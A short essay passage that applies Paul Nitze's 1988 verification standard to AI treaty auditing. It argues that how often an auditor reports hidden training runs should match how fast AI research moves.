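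In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard doesn't require a judge. Small breaches can go unproven, but discovering a large one too late is a failure even if the proof is perfect. An auditor who reports every quarter might find a hidden training run three months late. Whether South could still respond would depend on how much North could achieve in those three months. The faster AI research moves, the more often the auditor would have to report.
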